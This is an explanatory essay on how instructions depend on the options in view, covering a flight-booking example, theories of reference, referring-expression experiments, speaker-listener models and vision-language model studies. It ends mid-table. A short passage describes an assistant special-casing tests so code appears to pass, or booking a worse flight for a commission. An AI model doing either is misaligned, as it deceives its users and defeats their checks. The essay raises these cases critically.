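# Instructions whose meaning depends on the available options

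## An instruction and the options behind it

People usually word instructions to distinguish what they want from the other options. "The red cup" is a good instruction when the other cups are blue, but a poor one in a shop where every cup is red. The meaning of an instruction therefore depends partly on alternatives that the speaker rarely mentions. If those alternatives change before anyone acts, the same words can pick out a different thing, several things, or nothing. Philosophers of language have worked on related puzzles for more than a century. The problem now has practical importance for people who build software assistants, because an assistant may apply one sentence to many situations that its user never saw.

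Suppose a traveller sees three flights on a booking page: a morning nonstop at $210, an afternoon flight with one stop at $150 and an evening flight with one stop at $130. The traveller tells an assistant, "book the morning flight", and the assistant books the nonstop. Here "the morning flight", "the nonstop" and "the $210 flight" all refer to the same flight. For the next trip, the traveller leaves the booking to the assistant, which has only the earlier instruction to go on. This time the search returns a morning flight with two stops and an afternoon nonstop, so the assistant has to find out or guess which one the traveller would take.

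### The terms

The *options in view* are the alternatives the person had in mind when giving the instruction, here the three flights on the page. They may be fewer than the alternatives that existed, since the page may have left out a second airport and the traveller may never have thought of the train. The *options at execution* are the alternatives open to whoever carries out the instruction when they act. Any difference between these two sets is an *option change*. An option change doesn't require time to pass. An assistant that searches more airlines than the traveller did faces one even if it books a minute later.

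"The morning flight" is a *referring expression*, meaning words that a speaker uses to single out one thing from a set. Such expressions can be short because the set already excludes most of the other things they could describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) gives the example "The table is covered with books", which a listener in a room with one table will accept as true, although the world contains many other tables. (The philosopher P. F. Strawson used such cases against Bertrand Russell, whose analysis implies that the sentence is true only if there is exactly one table anywhere.) Similarly, "the morning flight" fits thousands of departures on any given day but only one of those on the traveller's page.

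A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an instruction as a partial policy, which specifies an action for some situations but not others. "Book the morning flight" specifies what to do when a page shows one morning flight, but not when it shows none. Many complete policies agree with this instruction on the first trip. "Take the earliest departure", "take the fewest stops" and "take the most expensive fare" all lead to the $210 nonstop, so an observer who saw only that booking could not tell which of them the assistant was following.

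A traveller's preferences can also be written as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much someone wants it. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) uses a flight-booking game to study what requests reveal about preferences. Its reward function is simple. Each feature of a flight (carrier, price and so on) gets a weight, and the value of the flight is the weighted sum. One imaginary traveller, an early riser, would pay $100 extra to leave in the morning and doesn't mind stops. Another, a connection-hater, would pay $100 to avoid each stop and doesn't care when the plane leaves. The table gives the value of each flight to each traveller in dollars, after subtracting the fare, and assumes that both flights on the next trip cost the same amount, F.

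| Flight | Early riser | Connection-hater |
|---|---|---|
| First trip: morning, nonstop, $210 | −110 | −210 |
| First trip: afternoon, one stop, $150 | −150 | −250 |
| First trip: evening, one stop, $130 | −130 | −230 |
| Next trip: morning, two stops | 100 − F | −200 − F |
| Next trip: afternoon, nonstop | −F | −F |

On the first trip, both travellers do best with the morning nonstop, and both could sincerely ask for it in the same four words. On the next trip, the early riser is $100 better off flying in the morning, while the connection-hater is $200 better off flying in the afternoon. An assistant that treats them alike because they gave the same instruction will choose the wrong flight for one of them.

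A *proxy* is a feature that accompanies the intended goal in training but may not accompany it later. Here, the training is the one booking the assistant had to learn from. For the connection-hater, a morning departure was a proxy for a nonstop flight. For the early riser, a nonstop flight was a proxy for a morning departure, so an assistant that learned to look for nonstops has learned the proxy. The assistant can't tell from the first booking which feature is the goal.

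The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose developers train an assistant on a thousand bookings from an airport where every nonstop leaves before noon, then use it at an airport with afternoon nonstops. Researchers call this a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained or instructed for and those it encounters later. The term covers more than changes in the available options; it also includes, for example, users starting to write in another language. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the assistant still books flights competently but aims for morning departures when its users wanted nonstops.

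The last term is *scope*, the set of actions an instruction authorizes, as distinct from those the system can take. An assistant that holds the traveller's card details and passwords could cancel last week's ticket, spend the loyalty points or hire a car. "Book the morning flight" authorizes the purchase of one ticket. Strictly, it doesn't authorize any purchase for the next trip, which the traveller authorized separately by leaving the booking to the assistant. New options can let an assistant do more without widening the scope of its instructions.

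### The words, the occasion and the lasting goal

What the words of an instruction mean can differ from what the speaker wanted done on that occasion, and both can differ from the lasting goal behind the request. The table of values concerns the lasting goal. The difference between what the words mean and what the speaker wanted is an older topic in philosophy.

In *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, Donnellan (1966) argued that people use a phrase like "the book on the table" in two ways. In the referential use, the speaker uses the phrase to direct the hearer to one particular thing, and another phrase might have worked as well. In the attributive use, the speaker means whatever fits the description. Suppose someone says "Bring me the book on the table" with a certain book in mind, but that book is beside the table. A sensible helper brings it and asks whether it is the right one. Now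 suppose the speaker has just heard that somebody put a book on a prize antique table, where nothing should go, and gives the same order. If there is no book on that table, nobody can obey the order, because no book from elsewhere in the room will do.

The traveller who looked at the page and said "the morning flight" was using the phrase referentially, to pick out the $210 nonstop. If the page had misprinted the departure time and that flight really left at 12:20, the assistant should still have booked it, or at least asked. A travel office might give the same instruction before anyone has looked at a timetable, because the meeting starts at two. The office means whichever flight leaves in the morning. If none does, the assistant should book nothing and report back.

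According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saul Kripke answered Donnellan that these cases don't show the phrase itself referring in a second way. Convention determines what the words refer to, if anything, and the speaker separately has a referent in mind, which hearers are often good at identifying. Leth (2020) replied in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction* that this distinction doesn't apply to actual exchanges, because hearers are always concerned with what the speaker was referring to. For someone filling an order, Leth seems right about the first trip, since the traveller wanted that plane and an assistant that found it through a misprint would have done its job. But Alfred MacKay objected that Donnellan's view would let speakers mean anything by any phrase, and a traveller who says "the morning flight" can't reasonably complain about not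 getting the evening one.

On the next trip, though, the speaker's target is no help, because there isn't one. The traveller never saw the new list and had no flight on it in mind. The assistant is left with the words, which fit the two-stop flight, and whatever it can work out about the lasting goal. (If the traveller looks at the new list and says "book the morning flight" again, that is a new instruction with new options in view, and the assistant should simply do it.)

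*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models, makes a related distinction between a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and "background desiderata", the standards a user would expect an answer to meet but wouldn't think to mention. A programmer who asks for one bug fix presumably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. The programmer also presumably doesn't want the code rewritten in another language.

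Unspoken standards like this are especially vulnerable when the options change, because people have no reason to mention a standard that every option they can see already meets. No flight on the first page had more than one stop, so the traveller had no reason to say "but nothing with two stops", and the assistant has never seen the traveller accept or turn down a two-stop flight.

### Ambiguity, changed minds and disregard

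Several other things can go wrong between a person and an assistant, and some of them look much like this from outside.

An instruction can be ambiguous from the start. If the first page had listed two morning flights, "the morning flight" would have fit both, and the assistant could have noticed this at once and asked which one. In the actual example there was only one morning flight, so there was nothing to ask. The instruction was ambiguous about the reason for the choice in a loose sense, but so is nearly every instruction, since people seldom give their full reasons. Lin and colleagues note that even players in the flight game who tried to spell out all their preferences left it unclear how they would trade one feature against another. It seems better to keep the word "ambiguous" for instructions that fit more than one of the options in view. The word "morning" means the same on both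 trips, so the problem isn't a double meaning either. Donnellan likewise held that the two uses of a description don't seem to rest on any ambiguity of grammar or word meaning.

A traveller may choose differently because the options have changed or because they have changed their mind. Someone who hates connections and flies in the morning in March and in the afternoon in May may look fickle from the booking history, but in the table the same preferences produce both choices. In the flight game, Lin and colleagues gave the player acting as the customer a fixed reward function and showed both players three new flights in every round, so the best flight could have quite different features from one round to the next while the preferences stayed the same. Outside a game, a rough test is to show the traveller the original three flights again. If they still pick the morning nonstop, they have not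 changed their mind about those flights, and the new options are the likelier explanation of the new choice. If they now pick the $130 evening flight, their mind or their budget has changed, and the assistant could not have learned that from the old instruction.

An assistant can also disregard a request it understands. It might know that the traveller wants a nonstop and book the two-stop flight anyway, perhaps because the airline pays its maker a commission. Better interpretation would not help there, because the assistant already has the right interpretation. But the booking record looks the same whether the assistant misread the request or disregarded it. Askell and colleagues discuss a request to edit some code so that the tests don't fail. An assistant could satisfy those words by writing code that recognises the tests and special-cases them. If it took passing the tests to be all the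 user wanted, it misread the request; if it knew that the user wanted working code, it disregarded the request. The edited file is identical in both cases. They say the assistant should infer that the user probably wants working code, and should tell the user if it can't find a proper general solution.

An assistant can also err in the opposite direction, by deciding that the traveller "really" wants nonstops and booking the afternoon flight without asking. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, has warned against both errors. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not fully anticipate, while one that privately settles what a person really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. Mowshowitz reports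 that the new text also tells the model to check with the user when a new opportunity comes up that the user might want, and to draw on the user's history without overgeneralising from it. In this case, one morning booking provides little history to draw on. These documents record two companies' aims and do not establish how their models actually behave.

### One instruction, many later choices

The difficulty would not have mattered if the traveller had asked for only one ticket. It grows with the number of choices that depend on a single instruction. Sumers and colleagues measured this with a toy problem about picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds of mushroom and each patch contains three of them, so 84 patches are possible. A speaker who knows the value of every kind sees the first patch and says one thing to a listener, who then picks one mushroom from that patch and one from each later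 patch. When the listener makes only one choice, an instruction that names a mushroom earns an average reward of 1.75, the theoretical maximum.

With ten choices, the speaker has seen one patch and the listener will face nine more that are unknown to the speaker. Each mushroom grows in only 28 of the 84 patches. In the other 56, an instruction to pick that mushroom is useless, and the model's listener, who takes words strictly literally, picks at random. Even where the named mushroom does grow, a better one may grow beside it. Over longer runs, speakers in the simulation did better by describing a feature's value, for instance by saying that green mushrooms are good. People's own messages in the flight game showed similar contrasts. "i like the flight that is $64" is close to useless for any other set of flights, whereas "anything but american" still rules something out.

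Random picking simplifies the model, and a real assistant would presumably ask or make an informed guess. But the flight example is harder than the mushroom example in one respect. When the named mushroom is missing, the listener knows that it has no guidance. Most timetables include some morning flight, so "the morning flight" usually matches something, and the assistant may never have an obvious reason to ask.

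Developers are giving their systems longer tasks. Askell and colleagues note that Claude increasingly carries out long multistep tasks with greater autonomy, and OpenAI, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), says its models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, partly because their actions have growing consequences. In long tasks, earlier choices can change later options, whereas each patch in the mushroom problem is drawn independently of what the listener picked before. An assistant that books a flight, for example, also narrows the choice of hotels and of trains from the airport. By the tenth step, some of the options it faces result from its own earlier choices, and the person who gave the instruction did not have those options in mind.

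## How speakers choose words to separate one option from the rest

The traveller in the flight example could say "the morning flight" because the other two flights left later in the day. With a second morning flight on the page, the traveller would probably have added "nonstop" or the price. *Reference production* is the study of how people word a description so that a hearer finds the right object. The wording also affects how well the description identifies the intended option when the options change.

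### Enough information and no more

Most of this research starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 proposed several maxims that hearers expect a cooperative speaker to follow. His maxim of quantity has two parts. The first is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and the second is not to make it more informative than that. If a dalmatian is sitting beside a cat, "the dog" satisfies both parts. "The animal" could refer to either one, and "the dalmatian" is more specific than the hearer needs.

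Speakers mostly say enough to identify an object, but they often say more than they need to. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of three pins: one big and blue, one big and red, and one small and blue. "The small pin" is enough to identify the last of these, yet speakers often say "the small blue pin". They are much less likely to mention size unnecessarily, and few say "the big red pin" when "the red pin" is enough.

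Speakers add unnecessary colour words more often than unnecessary size words. Pechmann described this asymmetry in 1989, and several other groups have found it since. Van Gompel and colleagues reported in 2019 that speakers added an unnecessary colour word 79% of the time when size was enough, and an unnecessary size word only 7% of the time when colour was enough. The rates depend on the scene. In two experiments, Koolen and colleagues (2013) showed people pictures of furniture. Speakers mentioned colour needlessly in 4% and 9% of descriptions when the pieces differed from one another in few ways, and in 24% and 18% when they differed in more.

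Pechmann's explanation was that people start talking before they have finished looking, and they notice colour first. Dale and Reiter turned a similar idea into an algorithm in 1995. It goes through an object's features in a fixed order, colour before size, and mentions each one that rules out at least one remaining object. For the small blue pin, "blue" rules out the red pin and "small" then rules out the big blue one, so it produces both words. For the red pin, "red" rules out everything else, so the algorithm never gets to size. Like people, the algorithm tends to add an extra colour word rather than an extra size word, but it adds the colour word every time, whereas people do so only some of the time.

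According to accounts like these, speakers add the extra word out of haste or habit. Degen and colleagues argue instead that the word often helps the hearer, and they built a model to show how.

### A speaker who weighs information against effort

The model begins with a *literal listener*, an imaginary hearer who uses only the dictionary meaning of the words. Write $u$ for the words and $o$ for an object, and let $L(u,o)$ be 1 if the words are true of the object and 0 if they aren't. The literal listener chooses at random among the objects that fit:

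$$P_L(o \mid u) = \frac{L(u,o)}{\sum_{o'} L(u,o')}$$

The speaker has a target object and imagines how this listener would react to each possible description. A description scores well if the listener would probably pick the target, and loses points for the effort of producing it:

$$U(u,o) = \beta_i \ln P_L(o \mid u) - \beta_c\, c(u), \qquad P_S(u \mid o) \propto e^{U(u,o)}$$

Here $c(u)$ is the effort the words take (measured by their length, for instance), and $\beta_i$ and $\beta_c$ are the weights the speaker gives to being informative and to saving effort. The second formula turns scores into probabilities, so the speaker is more likely, but not certain, to choose a better description.

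The target is the small blue pin, the speaker can say only "big", "small", "blue" or "red", and no word carries a penalty. "Small" leads the listener to the target every time and "blue" half the time. With $\beta_i = 1$, the speaker says "small" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. As $\beta_i$ grows, the probability of "small" approaches 1. At $\beta_i = 0$, the speaker chooses among all four words with equal probability.

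This version can't explain the extra colour words. If two-word phrases are allowed, "small blue" also leads the listener to the target every time, so it is as informative as "small". Any penalty per word then counts against the longer phrase.

Degen and colleagues change only $L(u,o)$, letting it take any value between 0 and 1, because a pin can be more or less small, and speaker and hearer may draw the line in different places. In their illustration, a size word gets 0.8 for the objects it fits and 0.2 for the others, while a colour word, which is more clear-cut, gets 0.99 and 0.01. For a two-word phrase, the model multiplies the two values. Putting these numbers into the first formula gives the following.

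| Target | Words | Value for the target | Values for the other two pins | Chance the listener picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue pin | "small" | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Small blue pin | "small blue" | 0.792 | 0.198 and 0.002 | 0.80 |
| Big red pin | "red" | 0.99 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Big red pin | "big red" | 0.792 | 0.008 and 0.002 | 0.99 |

A listener who is unsure which pins count as small can still use "blue" to rule out the red one, but "big" adds almost nothing to "red". (Degen and colleagues report different figures, 0.48 and 0.50 for the first pair and 0.57 and 0.52 for the second, which result from exponentiating the graded values before dividing. In that version, adding "big" does slight harm.) With $\beta_i = 30$ and no cost, their model speaker says "small blue" 79% of the time and "big red" 7% of the time. These rates match van Gompel's, but Degen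 and colleagues chose the values 0.8 and 0.99 to produce that match. It therefore shows that the model can produce the asymmetry, but testing the model's predictions requires new data.

### Pins, bananas and dalmatians

The new data came from an online game. Two players saw the same objects in different positions, which made words like "left" useless. The program marked one object for the speaker, who typed a message, and the listener then clicked on an object.

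In the first experiment, 58 complete pairs of players saw scenes with a target and two to four other objects, all of one kind. Size was enough to identify the target on half of the relevant trials, and colour was enough on the other half. The experiment also varied the share of other objects that differed from the target in the unneeded feature, a measure called scene variation. For the small blue pin, one of the two other pins differs in colour, so the variation is 0.5. In 2,076 descriptions, the odds of an unneeded colour word were about 34 times the odds of an unneeded size word. Both kinds of unneeded word became more common as scene variation rose, but colour words increased more steeply. The fitted model's predictions correlated with speakers' choices at 0.99 across conditions and at 0.85 for individual items. The fitted values were 0.79 for size and 0.88 for colour, and the fitted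 penalty for using a word was close to zero.

The second experiment, with 61 pairs, tested the effect of typicality using seven foods, each in a usual colour, a less usual one and an odd one. Other participants had rated how typical each picture was of each word, and "banana" scored 0.98 for a yellow banana, 0.66 for a brown one and 0.42 for a blue one. The more typical the object, the less often speakers named its colour, even when a second banana made the colour necessary. In that situation, some speakers just said "banana" for the yellow one, presumably trusting the listener to pick the most typical, while everyone who described a blue banana mentioned its colour. The best version of the model combined the typicality ratings with fixed values for each type of word, and its predictions correlated with speakers' choices at 0.94.

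In the third experiment, speakers chose between nouns. They might identify a dalmatian beside a greyhound and a squirrel, where only "dalmatian" singles it out, or beside two unrelated objects, where "animal" would be enough. Speakers used the broadest noun in less than 2% of cases. They preferred the most specific noun only when another object of the same everyday kind was present, and even then 28% of descriptions used the everyday noun (such as "dog"), mostly with other details added. Word length mattered this time, as speakers were less willing to type "chihuahua" than "pug". The model captured the overall pattern (a correlation of 0.86 across individual targets) but predicted too many specific nouns.

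The model fits well, but it is less clear what its graded values represent. They can't be ordinary error rates, since the real listeners clicked on the wrong object less than 1% of the time. Degen and colleagues consider several readings, including how hard it is to see whether a word applies and how well the word has worked in the past. A 2014 result from Van Gompel and colleagues favours the first reading, because the asymmetry disappeared when size differences were obvious and colour differences barely visible. So there may be nothing special about colour, and speakers may simply add whichever words a hearer can easily check. Van Gompel's group has a rival model that also reproduces the basic asymmetry, and Degen and colleagues left a systematic comparison for later work.

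### Saying more when something may be hidden

In all of these experiments both players saw the same objects. An instruction whose options may change is closer to a conversation in which the hearer can see things that the speaker can't. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, studied that case. Their speaker averages over what might be hidden:

$$U(u,o) = \sum_{h} P(h)\, \ln P_L(o \mid u,\, C \cup \{h\}) - c(u)$$

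$C$ is the set of objects the speaker can see, and $h$ is a possible hidden object. $C$ corresponds to the options in view, and $C$ together with $h$ corresponds to the options at execution.

Each object had one of four shapes, four colours and four textures, giving 64 combinations. Suppose a blue checked star is the only star in view, and one hidden object is equally likely to be any of the 64. The hidden object fits "star" with probability 1/4, "blue star" with probability 1/16 and "blue checked star" with probability 1/64. A literal listener who guesses at random when two objects match would find the target 87.5%, 96.9% and 99.2% of the time, respectively. Each added word improves accuracy by less than the one before, until the gain is too small to justify typing another.

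In the first experiment, 83 pairs played with a three-by-three grid. On some trials, curtains covered two cells on the speaker's side, so the speaker knew that the listener might see objects there. When the target was the only visible object of its shape, the curtains made descriptions 1.25 words longer on average. The extra words named colour and, much more often, texture. They turned out to be unnecessary because the hidden objects never had the target's shape. On trials without curtains, a second visible object of the same shape added only 0.56 words.

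The second experiment repeated a well-known study by Keysar and colleagues (2003), in which an accomplice of the experimenters gave scripted instructions such as "the tape". The listener could see both a cassette tape and a roll of tape, but the roll was hidden from the speaker. Listeners often reached for the hidden object, and many psychologists concluded that people are bad at taking another person's point of view. Hawkins and colleagues had 116 pairs play, some with the original script and some with speakers who chose their own words. Listeners moved the hidden object on 51% of the critical trials with the script and on 20% without it. Unscripted speakers wrote descriptions like "the clear audio cassette tape", although they could see only one tape. Judges who saw the full grid rated these descriptions as a much worse fit for the hidden object than the scripted ones, even though the speakers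 didn't know what was hidden.

The extra words didn't always help, and three of the eight sets of objects produced most of the remaining errors. The worst set had a round brush and, hidden nearby, a flat brush so similar that almost no added detail separated them. To add the right word, a speaker has to guess how the hidden object will differ.

Listeners also adapted. Over four critical trials, the combined error rate of the two groups fell from 43% to 30% as players learned how much to rely on their partner's wording. But players got feedback after every mistake, and speakers could see curtains where something might be hidden. The experiments show that people word things more carefully when they know they are missing something. They didn't test what people do when nothing suggests that options are missing, as on a booking page that leaves out some flights with no sign that it has done so.

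### Keeping a wording after its reason has gone

Sometimes the speaker's options change during a conversation. Brennan and Clark argued in 1996 that when two people settle on a name for something, they form a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement to think of the object in a certain way. Speakers who had called a picture "the collie" because another dog was present often kept saying "collie" after the other dog had gone, when "dog" would have been enough. But people who had been saying "shoe" switched to "penny loafer" once other kinds of shoe appeared.

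Researchers disagree about why speakers keep using the old wording. *When conceptual pacts are broken* distinguishes a real agreement with one's partner from mere precedent, in which people reuse a word because they associate it with the object. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, doubt that names become entrenched. They note that speakers who say "collie" when only one dog is present may just be over-describing, as people ordinarily do without any pact.

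Two experiments involved larger changes. In one, nine pairs of players picked out puzzle pieces and then used them to build a toy animal. Players who had both been calling a piece "the wrench" would suddenly start calling it "the leg", without discussing the change. On 16 occasions the piece turned out not to fit as a leg, and the players immediately went back to calling it "the wrench".

The other experiment was a sliding-tile game for fifteen pairs. Each tile showed an animal, either as ordinary clip art or as an abstract figure made of geometric shapes, and some tiles stayed covered until a player moved them. A pair might have been saying "the camel" for some time when a second camel appeared. Before the rival appeared, players added a distinguishing word to 19.6% of their references to such animals, and afterwards to 53.2%. How often they had already used the name made no detectable difference.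 (With fifteen pairs this is weak evidence. The estimate was −0.07 per earlier use with a standard error of 0.09, which leaves room for a moderate effect.)

Brennan and Clark's results with the collie and Ibarra and Tanenhaus's results with the camels are compatible, because the options changed in opposite directions. People often keep an extra word after a rival option disappears, since it does no harm, but they quickly repair a name that no longer works because a new rival has appeared. This is a problem for instructions carried out later, because the repair depends on the speaker seeing the new rival. A traveller who has left the booking to an assistant never sees the second morning flight, and so doesn't change the wording.

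Wording that grew out of an earlier exchange may also be hard for outsiders to follow. In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues gave seven vision-language models (systems that take both pictures and text) recordings of pairs of people coining and reusing names for objects. The models had trouble identifying which objects the people meant.

### "The big one" and "the red one"

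Suppose a tray holds one large red cup and two small blue ones. "The red one" and "the big one" both identify the same cup. If somebody adds an enormous blue cup, "the big one" fits the new cup better, and a helper will bring the wrong cup without noticing a problem. "The red one" still works. If the added cup is small and red instead, "the red one" fits both red cups, but the helper can see that the phrase is ambiguous and ask which cup is meant.

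"The red one" and "the big one" therefore fail about equally often when a fourth cup is added, but in different ways. If cups come in four equally common colours, the new one is red a quarter of the time. If all the sizes come from the same range, the new one is the largest of the four also a quarter of the time. No new cup can stop the first one from being red, but a larger cup can stop it from being the big one. Degen and colleagues note that whether something is big depends on what people compare it with, and that one can judge the colour of an object shown alone but not whether it is big. (Colour also depends somewhat on context, since red hair and red wine are different reds.) Keysar's materials included an example of this problem, a "large candle" with an even larger candle hidden from the speaker. Among flights, "the early one" and "the cheap one" behave like "the big one". "The morning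 flight" behaves more like "the red one", since no other departure can stop a ten o'clock flight from leaving in the morning.

An extra word helps an instruction stay clear when new options are added if it names a feature that the new options are likely to lack. Speakers' ordinary habits already provide some of this protection. They hardly ever say "the animal" when "the dog" is as easy, so the instruction still identifies the dog if a cow is added. They also mention unusual colours, so "the blue banana" still identifies the right banana if a yellow one is added, whereas plain "banana" would fit the yellow one better.

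The protection is weakest where all the options look alike. Speakers add the fewest unneeded colour words when everything in view has the same colour. If every cup on the tray is red, hardly anyone will say "red", so the instruction won't help the listener choose if blue cups are added later. In the same way, the traveller had no reason to rule out two-stop flights. Speakers give more detail when the scene is varied, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that they may use the objects they see as a guide to those they don't. That would work well only when the new options resemble the old ones.

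Speakers can also leave out distinguishing details when the task makes their meaning clear. In a study by Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus, pairs of players copied each other's layouts of toy blocks, and over half of their references to a block with a similar one nearby didn't single it out. "Put it above the red block" caused no confusion with two red blocks in the area, because only one of them had enough space above it. If the other block also had enough space above it, the same sentence would be ambiguous.

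### Vision-language models as speakers

Software assistants also produce referring expressions whenever they restate a request or hand part of a task to another program. In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this. They collected 1,485 images, each with one marked object, and had people describe every object three times in writing and twice aloud. Two thirds of the images in each category contained several objects of the same kind, so naming the kind was not enough to identify the marked one.

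The models, which included GPT-4o, failed in three ways. Many of their descriptions fitted more than one object, many contained irrelevant detail, and the models tended to use combinations of visual features where people said where the object was. Asking for brevity shortened the descriptions but sometimes removed details needed to identify the object. These results may not hold for the newer models that have since replaced the ones tested.

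Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tried to solve the problem through training. They first trained a model to predict where a person's eyes would move while hearing a description word by word. They then used those predictions to reward a speaker model, the small open model Molmo-7B. One reward was given for each word that moved the predicted gaze closer to the target, and another for any description that brought the predicted gaze to the target at some point. For comparison, they trained other speakers with a listener that only pointed at its final answer. Human listeners then heard the descriptions and clicked on what they thought was meant.

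| Speaker | Average words | Listeners found the target | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 15.4 | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| Gaze, reward for moving closer | 4.0 | 75.5% | 5.1 |
| Gaze, reward for reaching the target | 9.5 | 80.0% | 7.0 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 18.1 | 86.0% | 8.8 |
| People | 3.4 | 92.5% | 3.9 |

No trained speaker had both the shortest descriptions and the best accuracy. The four-word speaker was about as accurate as the untrained model, and the most accurate speaker used more words than it had before training. In 50 examples examined more closely, gaze training cut the average number of unnecessary words from about 13 to as few as 3, but made the descriptions more ambiguous. People were briefer and clearer than any of the models in the table. Another trained speaker averaged 2.0 words, fewer than people used, but listeners found its targets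 66.8% of the time.

The four-word speaker came closest to people in relying mostly on location. For a small bowl in the corner of a photograph, it produced "Bottom-left", where a person had written "bowl on bottom left". Location works well in a photograph because nothing moves, but it would be a poor choice for a list of flights that the next search will reorder.

Longer descriptions weren't always safer. One of the wordier speakers described the same bowl at length and added that it was highlighted by a red box, which was there to tell the speaker which object to describe. The speakers in the curtain experiments allowed for a difference between their own view and their partner's, which models have done poorly in other settings as well. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024), speaker and listener stood at different points in the same computer-generated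 scene. Human pairs succeeded 87.6% of the time, and every model tested did far worse, both at describing objects and at finding them.

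## How listeners use the options to work out what was meant

Suppose a dinner guest says "pass the fish" when there are two fish dishes on the table. The phrase fits both, but the host will probably pass the one on the host's side, because the guest could have taken the other one. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show how hearers go beyond the literal words. The host's reasoning depends on where the dishes were when the guest spoke. If somebody swaps them before the host looks up, the same reasoning will lead the host to pass the wrong one.

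A literal listener can't reason like this, because it only checks which options the words fit. A *pragmatic listener* is a model of a hearer who also considers why the speaker chose these words over others.

### The pragmatic listener

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe the standard model. The listener starts with a prior $P(o)$, the probability that the speaker would want to talk about object $o$ at all. After hearing the words $u$, the listener multiplies this by the probability that a speaker who meant $o$ would have said $u$:

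$$P_{PL}(o \mid u) = \frac{P(o)\,P_S(u \mid o)}{\sum_{o'} P(o')\,P_S(u \mid o')}$$

$P_S$ is the speaker from the previous section, who prefers words that would lead a literal listener to the target. The weight this speaker gives to being informative is usually called the *rationality parameter*, written $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 1 and no word carries a penalty, the speaker uses only words that are true of the target, and is twice as likely to use a word that fits one object as a word that fits two.

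Scontras and colleagues work through an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and each object is equally likely to be the target. Here is the probability of each word for each target.

| Target | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
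| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Both words for the blue square fit two objects, so the speaker is equally likely to use either. For the blue circle, "circle" fits nothing else, so the speaker prefers it to "blue" by two to one. A listener who hears "blue" reads down the first column, and the priors cancel because they are equal:

$$P_{PL}(\text{blue square} \mid \text{"blue"}) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6$$

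In words, the speaker probably means the blue square, because a speaker who meant the blue circle would more likely have said "circle".

If the green square is replaced with a green circle, "square" fits only the blue square, and "circle" fits two objects. The speaker therefore says "blue" for the blue square with probability 1/3 and for the blue circle with probability 1/2. The probability that "blue" means the blue square falls to (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4, and the listener now prefers the blue circle. "Blue" doesn't fit the green object, which matters only because it determines how useful the other words would have been. A literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

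This means the pragmatic listener can misread the speaker when the options change. Suppose the speaker says "blue" when the green square is one of the options, and the swap happens before the listener arrives. The speaker means the blue square with probability 0.6. A listener who applies the formula to the new objects picks the blue circle and is right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two blue objects. A listener who applies it to the objects the speaker saw picks the blue square and is right 60% of the time.

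The gap widens as $\alpha$ increases. As *Colors in Context* (2017) explains, the more reliably speakers choose the best word, the more a listener should infer when they choose a different one. At $\alpha = 4$, the listener who uses the speaker's objects is right 89% of the time, compared with 11% for the listener who uses the new ones. Sumers and colleagues note more generally that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong inferences.

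A listener's prior beliefs can outweigh the speaker's choice of words. If the listener already thought the blue circle was four times as likely as the blue square, hearing "blue" in the original set raises the blue square's probability only from 0.20 to 0.27. The word is evidence for the square, but the listener still expects the circle. Scontras and colleagues therefore distinguish what a listener ends up believing from what the choice of words contributed to that belief.

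### How far people reason this way

The model's reputation comes largely from a short experiment. Frank and Goodman (*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, 2012) showed people sets of three objects and asked them to bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word. A second group made the same bets about a word they didn't know, which measured how much each object stood out. The researchers used the second group's bets as the model's prior. The model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the bets of the 263 listeners, or at 0.87 without the cases where it predicted 0 or 100%.

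Sikos and colleagues found that this correlation is weak evidence of pragmatic reasoning. In about a third of the items, the word fitted only one object. In about another 40%, reasoning could not separate the candidates. Only about 17% had the structure of the blue-square example, where reasoning about the speaker favours one object. They then ran three experiments comparing the pragmatic model with a model of a literal listener who also knows which objects stand out. The pragmatic model fitted people's choices well, but no better than the literal one. They concluded that speakers in these games choose informative words, but listeners rarely take this into account.

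A replication by Qing and Franke, which used only items of the blue-square type, is harder to interpret. One set of objects contained a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, with the green circle corresponding to the blue square. When people heard an unknown word, they chose the green circle 12% of the time, the green square 30% and the blue circle 58%. The table shows the share who chose the green circle when they knew the word, and the two models' predictions from those priors with $\alpha = 1$.

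| Word | Literal listener with priors | Pragmatic listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| "circle" | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

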